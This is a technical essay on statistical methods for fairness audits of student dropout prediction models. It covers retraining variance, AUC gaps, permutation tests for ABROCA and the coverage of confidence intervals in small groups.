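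Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, measured the effect of retraining separately. They trained a small neural network 50 times to predict income from census data, using the same training and test split each time. Their fairness metric was average odds, the mean of the absolute gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Average odds varied widely between runs, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. Changing only the order of the training cases produced almost the full range of results, while changing only the initial weights had little effect.

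Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the rarest of the four combinations of sex and income. After the model's overall accuracy had settled, the share of them whose predicted class changed at least once with further training was almost twice that of any other combination. The corresponding group in the university's data is the minority dropouts, who also have the noisiest test results.

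Ganesh and colleagues found a way to estimate this variation from a single training run. They compared the final models of 200 training runs with the versions of one model saved after each pass through the data. The two sets of average odds values had nearly the same distribution, so an auditor with access to the saved versions may not need to retrain the model. They also showed that rearranging the cases in one final pass could shift accuracy from one group to another with little effect on overall performance. A developer could misuse this to make a gap look smaller or larger.

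A larger test set doesn't reduce retraining variation, as Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) showed for speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They compared the rates of wrongly transcribed words between groups of speakers, using six seeds. One of their test sets had 2,333 recordings with accent labels, only 51 from one of the accent groups. When they replaced it with a set of 8,998 recordings, about 1,500 per group, the uncertainty interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

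In another of their tests, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.7 percentage points across seeds. The usual 95% interval, based on resampling the test recordings from a single run, was only 1.8 points wide. The seed had much less influence on most measures when the training data was 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460 hours. The study separates the two kinds of error, but it doesn't show that retraining affects small groups most, because Ginjala and colleagues had only six runs per setting to estimate the spread and their worst-served group wasn't the smallest.

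Simple models can vary much less between seeds. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of a system that warns universities about struggling students, includes 20 runs of a procedure for correcting unfair predictions, which trains a logistic regression. The largest change in any group's rates was 0.005, in the false positive rate of 778 cases with unknown age. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, which every seed should reach. But the published rates imply that this group had about 220 negatives, so its false positive rate still has a sampling error of about 0.03, however little it varies between seeds.

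Training on a different sample can change even a logistic regression, and rerunning it with a new seed doesn't test for this. Cooper and colleagues studied how much predictions vary when the training examples change. According to the summary in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), predictions for some people varied so much between models that the decisions were effectively arbitrary. They developed a method that combines many models and makes no prediction when the models disagree too much. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) concludes that the problem is so widespread that it is "arguably unreasonable to assign these metrics much value in practice", where "these metrics" means measures of both fairness and accuracy.

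That conclusion matters most when someone compares methods, for example to claim that one algorithm is fairer than another. It matters less when a university has already chosen its model and wants to know how well that model works for the minority, because the other models it might have trained don't affect this year's students. But a developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap is partly selecting for luck in the test data. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), earlier research found that choices in design and evaluation can also give one model very different fairness scores, which allows someone to "hack" the metric.

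### Groups whose members have similar risks

A true gap in AUC can exist even if the model is as good as possible for both groups. AUC depends on how much the members of a group differ in risk, which is part of what medical statisticians call case mix. If everyone in a group has nearly the same risk of dropping out, who drops out is largely a matter of chance, and no model can rank the dropouts far above the others.

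Imagine a perfect risk model, which gives every student their actual probability of dropping out. In the majority, half the students have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 18%. In the minority, half have a risk of 8% and half a risk of 12%. The prevalence is 10% in both groups, but the model's AUC is 0.72 for the majority and 0.56 for the minority. With unlimited data, an audit would measure an AUC gap of −0.17.

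These values follow from a short calculation. Take two students from the same group with risks r and r′, where r is higher. The higher-risk student drops out and the other stays with probability r(1 − r′), and the reverse happens with probability r′(1 − r). The difference between these probabilities is r − r′, so the model's advantage over guessing depends on how far apart the risks are. Averaging over all pairs gives

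AUC of a perfect risk model = ½ + E|r − r′| / [4π(1 − π)]

where π is the prevalence and E|r − r′| is the average absolute difference in risk between two random members of the group. It is 0.08 in the majority and 0.02 in the minority. If every minority student had a risk of exactly 10%, it would be zero and the AUC would be 0.5.

The perfect model treats people equally in the sense that students with the same risk get the same score in either group, but the consequences can still be very unequal. If the university offers counselling to everyone with a risk above 15%, it reaches 90% of the majority's future dropouts and none of the minority's. An auditor might reasonably object to this policy, but retraining the model on more minority students wouldn't change the result.

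Chen and colleagues use "noise" to mean the error that even the best possible model makes with the available information. They prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can equalise its error rates only by using new information or by predicting less well than it could. In the census data, one method gave a lowest achievable error rate of 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women.

New variables can help when risks look similar only because the data omits what distinguishes them. Suppose the university records library visits and attendance for students who live on campus, but almost nothing for those who commute. If most minority students commute, their predicted risks will cluster around the group's average even if their real risks vary widely. Chen and colleagues found a possible case of this among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of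 high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded variables may explain more of the variation in men's pay in these jobs, and that more detailed job categories could reduce the difference.

An auditor can check for case mix by putting the model's predicted risks into the formula for each group. If the predictions are well calibrated in both groups, and the calculated AUCs differ about as much as the measured ones, the gap comes from how widely the predicted risks are spread. Calibration is hard to verify in a group with ten dropouts, though. The check also can't show whether better data would reveal larger differences in risk between students. For example, if 10% of minority students drop out, a model that gives each of them a risk of 10% is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, and its calculated AUC is 0.5.

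## How can one test whether a gap exceeds chance?

The same ABROCA can be strong evidence of a difference in one audit and no evidence in another. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, three of four neural networks had an ABROCA of 0.018 between pupils eligible for free school meals and other pupils. The test set contained 1,702 eligible pupils and 5,085 others, and none of 200 simulated chance results was as large. When the researchers examined the fourth network separately for each of 195 maths skills, chance alone produced a median ABROCA of 0.018.

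A test has to account for the class counts. For the AUC gap, a standard test does this through the standard error. ABROCA has no usable standard error when the true gap is zero, so an auditor has to use the audit's own data to generate the ABROCA values that could arise by chance.

### Dividing the AUC gap by its standard error

For two independent groups, the test statistic is

z = AUC gap / SE(AUC gap)

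If the true gap is zero and the samples are large, z follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of audits. A value outside that range is therefore significant at the usual 5% threshold.

Suppose two audits of 1,000 students both find an AUC of 0.80 for the majority and 0.70 for the minority. The standard errors come from Hanley and McNeil's formula, and the class counts show dropouts / stayers.

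| Majority | Minority | AUC gap | SE of the gap | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | −0.10 | 0.031 | −3.3 | 0.001 |
| 90 / 810 | 10 / 90 | −0.10 | 0.100 | −1.0 | 0.32 |

Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large in the balanced audit but could easily produce one in the uneven audit. The gap in the uneven audit would be significant only if the minority's AUC fell to just below 0.60.

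The calculation needs only the two AUCs and their standard errors, so readers can test a gap even when a paper reports no p-value for it. MedCalc's online calculator, *Comparison of AUC of independent ROC curves*, takes these four numbers as input. The test doesn't work for comparing a group with the whole population, because the group's members are in both samples.

Statistical software usually estimates the standard errors with DeLong's method. According to *Compare two ROC curves*, the manual page for a widely used function in R's pROC package, the version of the test for separate groups uses a t-distribution, which allows for unequal group sizes and variances. The function also has a version for two models tested on the same people, and uses it by default if both curves have identical lists of outcomes. An auditor who has 250 dropouts and 250 stayers in each group, and sorts both files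 by outcome, would therefore get the wrong version unless they set the pairing option by hand.

### When the normal approximation fails

The z-test can be badly wrong for very small groups. Choi and colleagues simulated a group of ten students with one dropout, nine stayers and a true AUC of 0.9. In about 61% of samples, the dropout outscores all nine stayers, so the group's measured AUC is 1 and Hanley and McNeil's formula gives it a standard error of zero. If an audit compares this group with 990 other students for whom the model is equally good, only the larger group's standard error of 0.021 remains, and a gap of 0.10 has a z of 4.8. An auditor using the test would therefore call a fair model biased in well over half of audits.

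Using the same AUC for both groups in the formula is better, because the test assumes equal AUCs. With an AUC of 0.9 for both, the standard error of the gap is 0.22 and z falls to 0.5. The gap still doesn't follow a normal distribution, because it moves in large steps and can fall much further than it can rise.

A high AUC is also a problem in somewhat larger groups, because the estimates cluster near 1 with a long tail below. In the extreme case where both groups have a measured AUC of 1, the estimated variances are zero and pROC always reports a p-value of 1, which its manual warns is misleading.

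DeLong's standard error is also unreliable with few positives. If a group's three dropouts happen to have similar ranks, the standard error can be too small, making an ordinary gap look significant. A test based on shuffling doesn't need a standard error or assume a normal distribution.

### Borchers's randomization test

Borchers proposed the following test for ABROCA. It uses the finished model's scores on the test data, so nobody has to retrain the model.

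1. Calculate ABROCA between the two groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the students. Each student keeps their score and outcome, and the groups keep their sizes, but membership is now random.
3. Calculate ABROCA between the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffled values that exceed the observed one.

Shuffling removes any link between group membership and model performance, so the ABROCA values computed after shuffling show how large ABROCA gets by chance with these students and group sizes. If 12 of 1,000 such values exceed the observed ABROCA, the p-value is 0.012.

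If no shuffled value is larger, step 5 gives a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. A common correction counts the observed grouping as one more possible arrangement:

p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports p-values on this scale. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

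The p-value also has random error because the shuffles are random. In that audit, one network's gap between men and women had a p-value of 0.025, since four of the 200 shuffled values were at least as large as the observed one. Another 200 shuffles could easily have produced two or six such values, giving a p-value of 0.015 or 0.035. This could have changed the conclusion, because the result was significant on its own but not after a correction for the audit's 44 tests. Using 10,000 shuffles would reduce the random error to about a seventh.

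When each student contributes many records, the auditor should shuffle whole students. Shuffling single records scatters a student's similar answers across both groups, so the test underestimates how large a gap chance can produce. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* shuffled students in its main tests but single answers in its tests for each skill, so it treats its count of 39 significant skills out of 195 as an upper limit.

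A bootstrap interval for ABROCA cannot replace the test, because the interval can lie entirely above zero even when the p-value is high. In the same audit, one network had an ABROCA of 0.005 for students from deprived areas, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.018, but the p-value was 0.75.

### Why no ready-made distribution replaces the shuffling

None of the four distributions that Borchers tried (normal, t, F and Weibull) fits ABROCA, so looking up a value in one of them can't reliably replace thousands of shuffles, even though it would take less computing. Borchers measured the misfit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the share of simulated values below some point and the share that the distribution predicts.

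The F-distribution was the worst, with differences of 0.689 for balanced data and 0.554 for imbalanced data. The normal and t-distributions fail because they are symmetrical and allow negative values. The Weibull distribution came closest, with differences of 0.091 and 0.076.

Borchers simulated 5,000 values for each setting. With that many values, a difference of about 0.02 is statistically significant, so the Weibull's misfit is several times larger than chance would explain. At the worst point, its prediction is off by eight or nine percentage points. Even an error of three points in the upper tail would matter, because a test meant to raise false alarms in 5% of audits could raise them in 2% or 8%.

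Even a better-fitting distribution would save little work, because an auditor would have to re-estimate its parameters for every audit, most likely by shuffling.

### What shuffling the labels assumes

Shuffling tests a stricter hypothesis than most auditors have in mind. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that both groups' data come from the same distribution, from a weak one, that the groups merely have the same value of some measure, such as the AUC. If the strong hypothesis holds, the test is exact, meaning it raises false alarms at the chosen rate however small the groups are, but if only the weak one holds, the rate can be much higher.

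The strong hypothesis also assumes that prevalence is the same in both groups. Suppose half of the 900 majority students drop out but only a tenth of the 100 minority students do, and the model ranks both groups equally well. The minority group has ten dropouts, but shuffling the group labels gives it a random tenth of all 460, or about 46. The shuffled groups therefore give much more precise ROC curves than the real ones, so an ordinary chance gap looks unusual by comparison.

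The table shows how much this matters for a shuffling test on the AUC gap, assuming normally distributed scores, a true AUC of 0.8 in both groups, and the average class counts after shuffling.

| Dropout rate, 900 majority students | Dropout rate, 100 minority students | Actual SE of the gap | SE in shuffled data | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.077 | 0.077 | 5% |
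| 50% | 10% | 0.074 | 0.046 | 22% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.050 | 0.066 | 1% |

ABROCA has the same problem, because its chance level is roughly proportional to these standard errors. In the second row, a fair model would typically have an ABROCA of 0.08, but the shuffled values would average about 0.05, so the test would flag too many fair models. In the third row, the test would instead miss many true gaps. Borchers's simulations used the same prevalence in both groups, so they couldn't show either error.

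A difference in prevalence barely distorts a permutation test when both rates are near one half. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, pupils eligible for free school meals answered 53% of questions correctly and other pupils answered 60% correctly. By a similar calculation, shuffling the group labels changes the variance of the smaller group's AUC by only about 3%. Dropout audits are more vulnerable to this distortion because a rare outcome can easily be twice as common in one group as in another.

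### Dividing by the standard error before comparing

DiCiccio and colleagues correct this by studentizing, which means dividing the observed gap by its standard error and each shuffled gap by the standard error computed from that shuffled sample. In the second row of the table, the shuffled gaps and their standard errors are both too small, so their ratio has about the right spread. DiCiccio and colleagues prove that the test on the AUC gap is then valid in large samples even if the groups have different prevalences and score distributions. The test remains exact when the distributions are identical.

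A simulation study compared the tests on false negative rates, using two groups of 200 people each. Positives made up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and the classifier missed 10% of positives in both. Over 10,000 simulations at the 5% level, plain shuffling raised a false alarm in 12.2% of cases, a basic bootstrap without studentizing in 10.8%, and the studentized test in 4.9%.

Shuffling tests can produce far more false positives when the spread of the data differs strongly between people. DiCiccio and colleagues also examined FairTest, a software package that uses a shuffling test to check whether a model's errors are correlated with a protected attribute. They simulated errors that were uncorrelated with the attribute but varied much more widely at some of its values than at others. FairTest wrongly reported a correlation in 75% of simulations, compared with 4% for the studentized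 version of the test.

Studentizing also helps an auditor identify which group is worse off. A plain shuffling test can reject the null hypothesis because the groups' spreads differ, and the auditor may then mistake the sign of a chance gap for the direction of the bias. In large samples, an auditor using the studentized test at the 5% level identifies the wrong group in at most 2.5% of audits.

The algorithm printed in the paper counts the shuffled values that are smaller than the observed one, which would give the largest gaps the largest p-values. Anyone who implements the method should therefore check the direction of the count.

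In tiny groups, studentizing makes the test depend again on an unreliable standard error, since a shuffled group that happens to be perfectly ranked has an estimated error of zero. The proof also assumes that the measure is roughly normal in large samples. ABROCA isn't normal when the true gap is zero, so dividing it by a bootstrap standard error may correct its overall scale, but the proof doesn't cover the resulting test.

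### Shuffling within each outcome

ABROCA needs a different solution, and DiCiccio and colleagues describe one that also suits small groups. The auditor shuffles the group labels separately among the dropouts and among the stayers, rather than among all students at once. A minority with 10 dropouts and 90 stayers therefore keeps those counts in every shuffled sample. Even if the groups' dropout rates differ, the test is exact as long as the dropouts' scores have the same distribution in both groups and so do the stayers' scores.

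This also guarantees that every shuffled group has an ROC curve. Under ordinary shuffling, a group of ten with a prevalence of 10% would have no dropouts, and therefore no ROC curve, in about 35% of shuffles.

In the earlier example of a group of ten, the z-test gave 4.8 for a fair model, but shuffling within outcomes shows that the gap is far from significant. In about 61% of the shuffled samples, the group's one dropout again outscores all nine stayers and the gap is again close to 0.10.

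The condition on the scores is still slightly stricter than requiring equal ROC curves. If the model scores every minority student half a standard deviation too high, the groups have the same ROC curve but different score distributions. With 10% minority students, the shuffled groups would have an AUC of about 0.797 instead of 0.80, so the error is negligible. A much larger shift between groups of similar size would noticeably lower the shuffled groups' AUC and make the test too conservative.

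### Medical statisticians had already tested whole curves

Before ABROCA existed, medical statisticians comparing diagnostic tests had already solved most of the problem of determining whether an observed ABROCA reflects significant bias. Yet Borchers wrote in 2025 that no established test could determine this.

Venkatraman and Begg published their shuffling test for entire ROC curves in 1996, and Venkatraman published the version for separate groups in 2000. Pérez Fernández and colleagues explain that the test is based on the idea that two ROC curves are identical if every threshold for one has an equivalent threshold for the other, with the same true positive rate and false positive rate.

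The code for the test in the pROC software, by Robin, Hainard and colleagues, in *R/venkatraman.R*, shows how it works for separate groups. It shuffles dropouts among dropouts and stayers among stayers. Instead of the area between ROC curves, it measures the area between two error curves, whose height at each threshold is

κ × false negative rate + (1 − κ) × false positive rate

Here κ is a single prevalence that the test assumes for both groups, usually the share of positives in the pooled data. The test compares the groups at thresholds that would flag the same share of people in each if both had this prevalence. It can therefore be used when the groups' actual prevalences differ, and another R package, clinfun, lets the user set κ for this purpose in its *Permutation test to compare ROC curve*.

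The pROC code has a mistake that affects groups of unequal size. It calculates κ by dividing the total number of positives by twice the size of the first group, instead of by the combined size of both groups. With 900 majority and 100 minority students and a prevalence of 10%, κ should be 0.10, but the code gives 0.056 if the majority is entered first and 0.5 if the minority is. The p-value can therefore depend on the order in which the groups are entered. The code also replaces scores with ranks within each group before shuffling. The highest score becomes 900 in the majority and 100 in the minority, and shuffling then mixes the two scales.

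Martínez-Camblor, Carleos and Corral (2011), in *Powerful nonparametric statistics to compare k independent ROC curves*, came closest to a test for ABROCA. They proposed three statistics based on distances between curves. One of them, which the R package nsROC uses by default, takes the average absolute distance between each group's curve and the mean of all the groups' curves. With two groups, the mean curve lies halfway between them, so each curve's distance from it is half the distance between the curves. According to nsROC's *Comparison of k independent ROC curves*, the package by default multiplies each distance by the square root of the group's number of positives. The sum is

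statistic = ½ × (√positives in group 1 + √positives in group 2) × ABROCA

With 90 majority and 10 minority dropouts, this is 6.3 times ABROCA. Shuffling within outcomes keeps the class counts fixed, so the multiplier is the same for every shuffle and doesn't affect the p-value. The procedure therefore tests ABROCA, and it was available eight years before Gardner and colleagues introduced the measure. nsROC can also shuffle the original scores instead of ranks, which is better for groups of unequal size.

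Neither pROC's nor nsROC's function has a setting for several records from the same student, so shuffling whole students still requires custom code. Shuffling whole students can be combined with shuffling within outcomes if no student is recorded as both a dropout and a stayer, but not if the same student has both right and wrong answers, as in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, because moving a student moves both outcomes at once.

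### Which test detects more?

If one group's ROC curve is higher everywhere, the true differences all have the same sign and add up in the AUC gap, while some of the random errors cancel. ABROCA has no advantage in this case, because its true value equals the absolute AUC gap and its chance level is higher. Its disadvantage is small, though, judging by Venkatraman and Begg's simulations with parallel curves.

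When the curves cross, the true differences between them also cancel in the AUC gap. For the equal-AUC crossing curves sketched at the start, a z-test on that gap would be significant in only 5% of audits, however many students they included. A test on ABROCA would detect the difference given enough students. Martínez-Camblor and colleagues found that their distance statistics detected differences more often than both the AUC test and Venkatraman's test when neither curve was higher throughout, and were "quite good otherwise".

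The AUC test can also be one-sided. An auditor who decides beforehand to check only whether the model ranks the minority less well can use a cut-off of −1.645 instead of −1.96. In the uneven audit, the gap would then have to reach only about −0.17, instead of about −0.20, to be significant. ABROCA has no sign, so it can't be used to test for a gap in one direction.

A university that knows how many students it can counsel may need neither test. It can instead use pROC to compare two groups' true positive rates at a chosen false positive rate. Borchers's test can't do this because it treats ABROCA as a single value. Small groups are no easier to audit this way. At a false positive rate of 0.20, the shares of dropouts found would have to differ by about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance in the balanced audit of 1,000 students, and by about 34 in the uneven one.

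The auditor should choose the test before seeing the results. Running both the AUC test and the ABROCA test at the 5% level and reporting whichever is significant raises the false alarm rate to between 5% and 10%.

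## Which confidence intervals can be trusted when a group is small?

In the uneven audit with ten minority dropouts, the minority's AUC was 0.10 below the majority's, with a p-value of 0.32. A p-value that high means chance could easily produce such a gap, but it doesn't measure how large the true gap might be. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. The simplest kind extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −0.30 to 0.10.

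If many auditors each drew their own sample and used the same method to compute a 95% confidence interval, 95% of the intervals should contain the true gap. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. When a group has few positives, coverage can fall far below 95%, and an auditor may not notice because a faulty interval often looks reassuringly narrow.

### An interval that includes zero

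Choi and colleagues recommend intervals over p-values because readers easily mistake a high p-value for evidence of fairness. But readers can make the same mistake with an interval. If the test and the interval use the same standard error, the interval includes zero whenever the p-value is above 0.05, so an auditor who only checks whether the interval includes zero learns nothing new. When an interval is wide and includes zero, Choi and colleagues suggest that "we might cautiously interpret the model as fair", though with considerable uncertainty. That seems too generous, because the interval above also includes −0.25, and a model with that gap could have an AUC of 0.80 for the majority and 0.55 for the minority, which is little better than guessing.

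To support a claim of fairness, an auditor has to decide beforehand which gaps are too small to matter, and the whole confidence interval has to lie within that range. Suppose the university would tolerate a gap of up to 0.05 in either direction. If the uneven audit had measured no gap, with an AUC of 0.80 in both groups, the interval would be −0.18 to 0.18, which is far too wide. Even the balanced audit of 1,000 students would give −0.055 to 0.055, which is still slightly too wide.

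### DeLong's interval and the logit transformation

DeLong's 95% interval for a single AUC is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Because an AUC can't exceed 1, the sampling error of a high AUC is skewed, but the interval is still symmetric. With 10 dropouts, 90 stayers and an AUC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.066, and the interval runs from 0.77 to an impossible 1.03.

A common remedy is to compute the interval on the logit scale, where logit(A) = log[A/(1 − A)] has no upper or lower limit:

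logit(AUC) ± 1.96 × SE / [AUC × (1 − AUC)]

Converting both ends back to AUCs gives 0.68 to 0.97. The interval now stays below 1 and extends much further down than up.

In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) compared both versions in 10,000 simulated samples per setting, with normally distributed scores. They call the untransformed version the Mann-Whitney interval, which Kampf and colleagues showed is the same as DeLong's. The table combines the two studies.

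| Positives / negatives | True AUC | Coverage without logit | Coverage with logit | Simulations by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 0.76 | 90% | not tested | Kampf and colleagues |
| 10 / 10 | 0.92 | 79% | not tested | Kampf and colleagues |
| 20 / 20 | 0.90 | 89% | 95–96% | Kottas and colleagues |
| 100 / 100 | 0.92 | 94% | not tested | Kampf and colleagues |

When coverage is 79%, about one interval in five misses the true AUC, four times as many as intended. The problem is worst for good models, because estimates of high AUCs have the most lopsided errors.

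These samples were balanced, unlike most groups in a dropout audit. When Kottas and colleagues simulated one positive for every nine negatives, with 4 to 20 positives in total, the median coverage of the logit interval across all their sample sizes and AUCs was only slightly below 95%. Coverage may have been worse for the smallest groups. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) also found coverage close to 95% for the logit interval, with as few as 63 cases for one AUC and 56 for a difference between two AUCs.

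Kottas and colleagues proposed a simpler interval for readers who know only a study's AUC and total sample size, which are often all that a fairness audit reports about a group. Its standard error is √[AUC(1 − AUC)/(0.75n − 1)], where n is the total sample size. This formula assumes equal class counts. For a group of 100 students with an AUC of 0.80, it gives 0.047 even if only ten of them dropped out, in which case the correct value is about twice as large. In the simulations with one positive for every nine negatives, the interval's median coverage was 76%.

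The logit interval can't be calculated if the model ranks a group perfectly, because the logit of 1 is infinite. An auditor can still find a lower limit by matching each dropout at random with a different stayer, which gives independent pairs. With ten dropouts, all ten pairs are in the right order, and the exact 95% interval for a proportion runs from 0.69 to 1. With one dropout, it runs from 0.03 to 1, so a perfect AUC is almost no evidence that the model ranks such a group well. This interval discards some information, but its coverage is at least 95% for groups of any size.

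### Newcombe's method for gaps in rates

For differences between error rates, Choi and colleagues recommend a method that Newcombe published in 1998. It starts with a separate interval for each group's rate, using Wilson's formula:

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of people it is based on, and z is 1.96. Unlike the simple interval, this one doesn't shrink to a point when the rate is 0 or 1. If a model finds all ten of a group's dropouts, the interval runs from 0.72 to 1.

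The method then combines the two intervals. Call the rates r₁ and r₂, their lower limits l₁ and l₂, and their upper limits u₁ and u₂. The gap r₁ − r₂ is smallest when the true r₁ is near its lower limit and the true r₂ near its upper limit, so

lower limit = (r₁ − r₂) − √[(r₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − r₂)²]

upper limit = (r₁ − r₂) + √[(u₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − l₂)²]

*Fairness Theatre* provides an example of a small group, the 42 students in its test data whose gender was unknown. The published rates imply that the model correctly predicted success, the positive outcome, for 12 of the 18 students in this group who succeeded (67%), compared with 93% of the successful men. Newcombe's interval for this gap of −0.26 is −0.49 to −0.09, so even with 18 students the direction of the gap is fairly clear, though its size is very uncertain. The false positive rate was 7 out of 24 (29%), compared with 41% for men, and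 the interval for that gap is −0.26 to 0.09. Three of the fairness corrections in the study raised the group's true positive rate from 0.667 to 0.722, a difference of one student.

The same two formulas work for an AUC gap if each group's limits come from the logit method. For the uneven audit with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80, they give −0.32 to 0.06 instead of −0.30 to 0.10. The interval shifts down because the minority's true AUC can plausibly be further below its estimate than above it.

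### Resampling a handful of positives

The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error. A computer draws a new sample from the audit's cases with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the percentile interval. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same values but moves the cut-offs, based on how many resampled values fall below the original estimate and how much the estimate changes when each case is left out in turn.

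pROC's *ci.auc*, a widely used function for AUC intervals, offers DeLong's method and a bootstrap, with 2,000 resamples by default. By default it also keeps the class counts fixed, so that no resample lacks positives.

Choi and colleagues advise auditors to use the bootstrap when they can't collect more data on a small group, since collecting more could reduce marginalised students' privacy. Their concern is reasonable, but the bootstrap works least well in the smallest groups. Resampling measures how much an estimate depends on the particular people in the sample, so it can't show how the estimate would have changed if the sample had included people unlike any of them.

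Percentile intervals can fail in their simulated group of ten students, which has one dropout and a true AUC of 0.9. In about 61% of samples, the dropout outscores all nine stayers, so the AUC is 1 in every resample that contains the dropout. In these samples, the percentile interval for the group's AUC runs from 1 to 1 and misses the true value. If the comparison group has 990 students and an AUC close to 0.9, the interval for the gap is roughly 0.06 to 0.14, so the auditor would report that a fair model favours the smaller group. A BCa interval can't be calculated, because the AUC is undefined when the only dropout is left out.

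Groups with a few more dropouts have a milder form of the problem. With two dropouts, there are only three possible resamples of them (the first twice, the second twice, or one of each). With five there are 126, and with seven there are 1,716. The bootstrap also understates the variance. The part due to the dropouts is (n₁ − 1)/n₁ of DeLong's value, where n₁ is the number of dropouts, so it is 50% too small with two dropouts, 20% with five and 10% with ten.

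*Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) tested how much this matters for credit scores, where defaults are often rare. The simulations had 250 borrowers who repaid, between 5 and 50 who defaulted, and a true AUC of 0.716. The bootstrap intervals were of the "basic" type, which mirrors the percentile limits around the estimate. Coverage was poor with 15 or fewer defaulters. In those settings, the untransformed normal interval did clearly better than the bootstrap, but its coverage was still below 95%. With 25 or more defaulters, the methods were about equal. Each setting had only 100 simulated samples, so a coverage of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points, and the exact number of defaulters at which the methods become equal is uncertain.

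The bootstrap fails in the same way for error rates. Suppose the model finds 90% of all dropouts in a group and the test data contain ten of them. In 35% of samples the model finds all ten, and the percentile interval is again 1 to 1. Its coverage is 65%, compared with 93% for Wilson's interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports substantial problems with the percentile bootstrap for proportions, but reports that the BCa version was reliable for rates below 0.9 with samples above 50. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling gave acceptable coverage at every sample size, because the resamples can then include an outcome missing from the real sample.

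BCa also improves on the percentile method for AUCs. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that BCa had significantly higher coverage for an AUC pooled over several classes, at every sample size tested. Higher coverage can still be too low, and BCa uses the same few resamples as the percentile method.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that bootstrap intervals "are not reliable when sample sizes are extremely small". They compared how often an income model gave favourable predictions to different groups, one of which had only two members in the test data, both girls under 18. The bootstrap interval for the gap between the girls' rate and everyone else's was −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The values imply that neither girl received a favourable prediction, so the girls' rate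 was zero in every resample and only the other group's rate varied. The Bayesian interval that Ferrara and colleagues propose for such groups was −0.190 to 0.488. Newcombe's method, which isn't Bayesian, gives a similarly wide interval of about −0.20 to 0.46 for the same data. For groups of 210 and 1,522, the bootstrap, normal and Bayesian intervals were nearly the same.

### Bootstrap intervals for ABROCA

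Even in large groups, the lower limit of a bootstrap interval for ABROCA is above zero by construction, because the two groups' ROC curves almost never match at every point in a resample.

Resampling also adds error. If the true curves coincide, sampling error still separates the measured curves at each false positive rate, and resampling adds a second random error of about the same size. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the resampled curves are typically √2 times as far apart as the curves from the original samples. In the uneven audit, where chance gives a fair model an ABROCA of about 0.085, the resampled values would average about 0.12. This explains why the ABROCA of 0.005 in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* lay at the very bottom of its interval.

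The upper limit is more useful because the added error makes it more likely to be too high than too low. An auditor with enough positives can treat it as a cautious estimate of how large the area might be. The auditor still needs the shuffling test to learn whether the area exceeds chance.

### The dropout data of Choi and colleagues

Choi and colleagues demonstrated both of their recommended intervals on a public data set of 3,630 university students. The positive outcome was graduation, which about 70% of the 2,381 women and 44% of the 1,249 men achieved. The model was a logistic regression with seven predictors, trained on 70% of the students and tested on the other 30%. The AUC was 0.722 for women and 0.690 for men, and the false positive rate, the share of dropouts classified as graduates, was 0.679 for women and 0.616 for men.

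One study used Newcombe's method for the difference in false positive rates and a BCa bootstrap with 10,000 resamples for the difference in AUCs. Both intervals included zero. Each bootstrap resample contained 3,630 students, the size of the full data set, although only about 1,089 were held out.

The held-out set should have contained about 500 women who graduated and 214 who dropped out, and 165 men who graduated and 210 who dropped out. With these counts, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of 0.019 for the women's AUC, 0.028 for the men's, and 0.034 for the gap. The table compares the published intervals with ones recalculated from the held-out students and from all 3,630 students. Each gap is the women's value minus the men's.

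| Measure | Gap | Published interval | From about 1,089 held-out students | From all 3,630 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.032 | −0.004 to 0.069 | −0.034 to 0.098 | −0.004 to 0.068 |
| False positive rate | 0.063 | −0.028 to 0.153 | −0.028 to 0.152 | 0.013 to 0.112 |

The width of the published interval for the false positive rate fits the number of held-out students, but the width of the one for the AUC fits all 3,630 students. The AUC interval is therefore only a little over half as wide as it should be. It still includes zero after the correction, but the corresponding p-value rises from about 0.09, which is close to significance, to about 0.34. If Choi and colleagues had also counted all 3,630 students for the false positive rate, that interval would have excluded zero and they would have reported a significant gap.

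The paper does not make clear whether the resamples included the training students or drew each held-out student more than three times on average. Either would make the interval too narrow for an estimate from the held-out students. A bootstrap simulates drawing another sample of the same size, so making 3,630 draws from 1,089 students simulates an audit more than three times as large as the real one.

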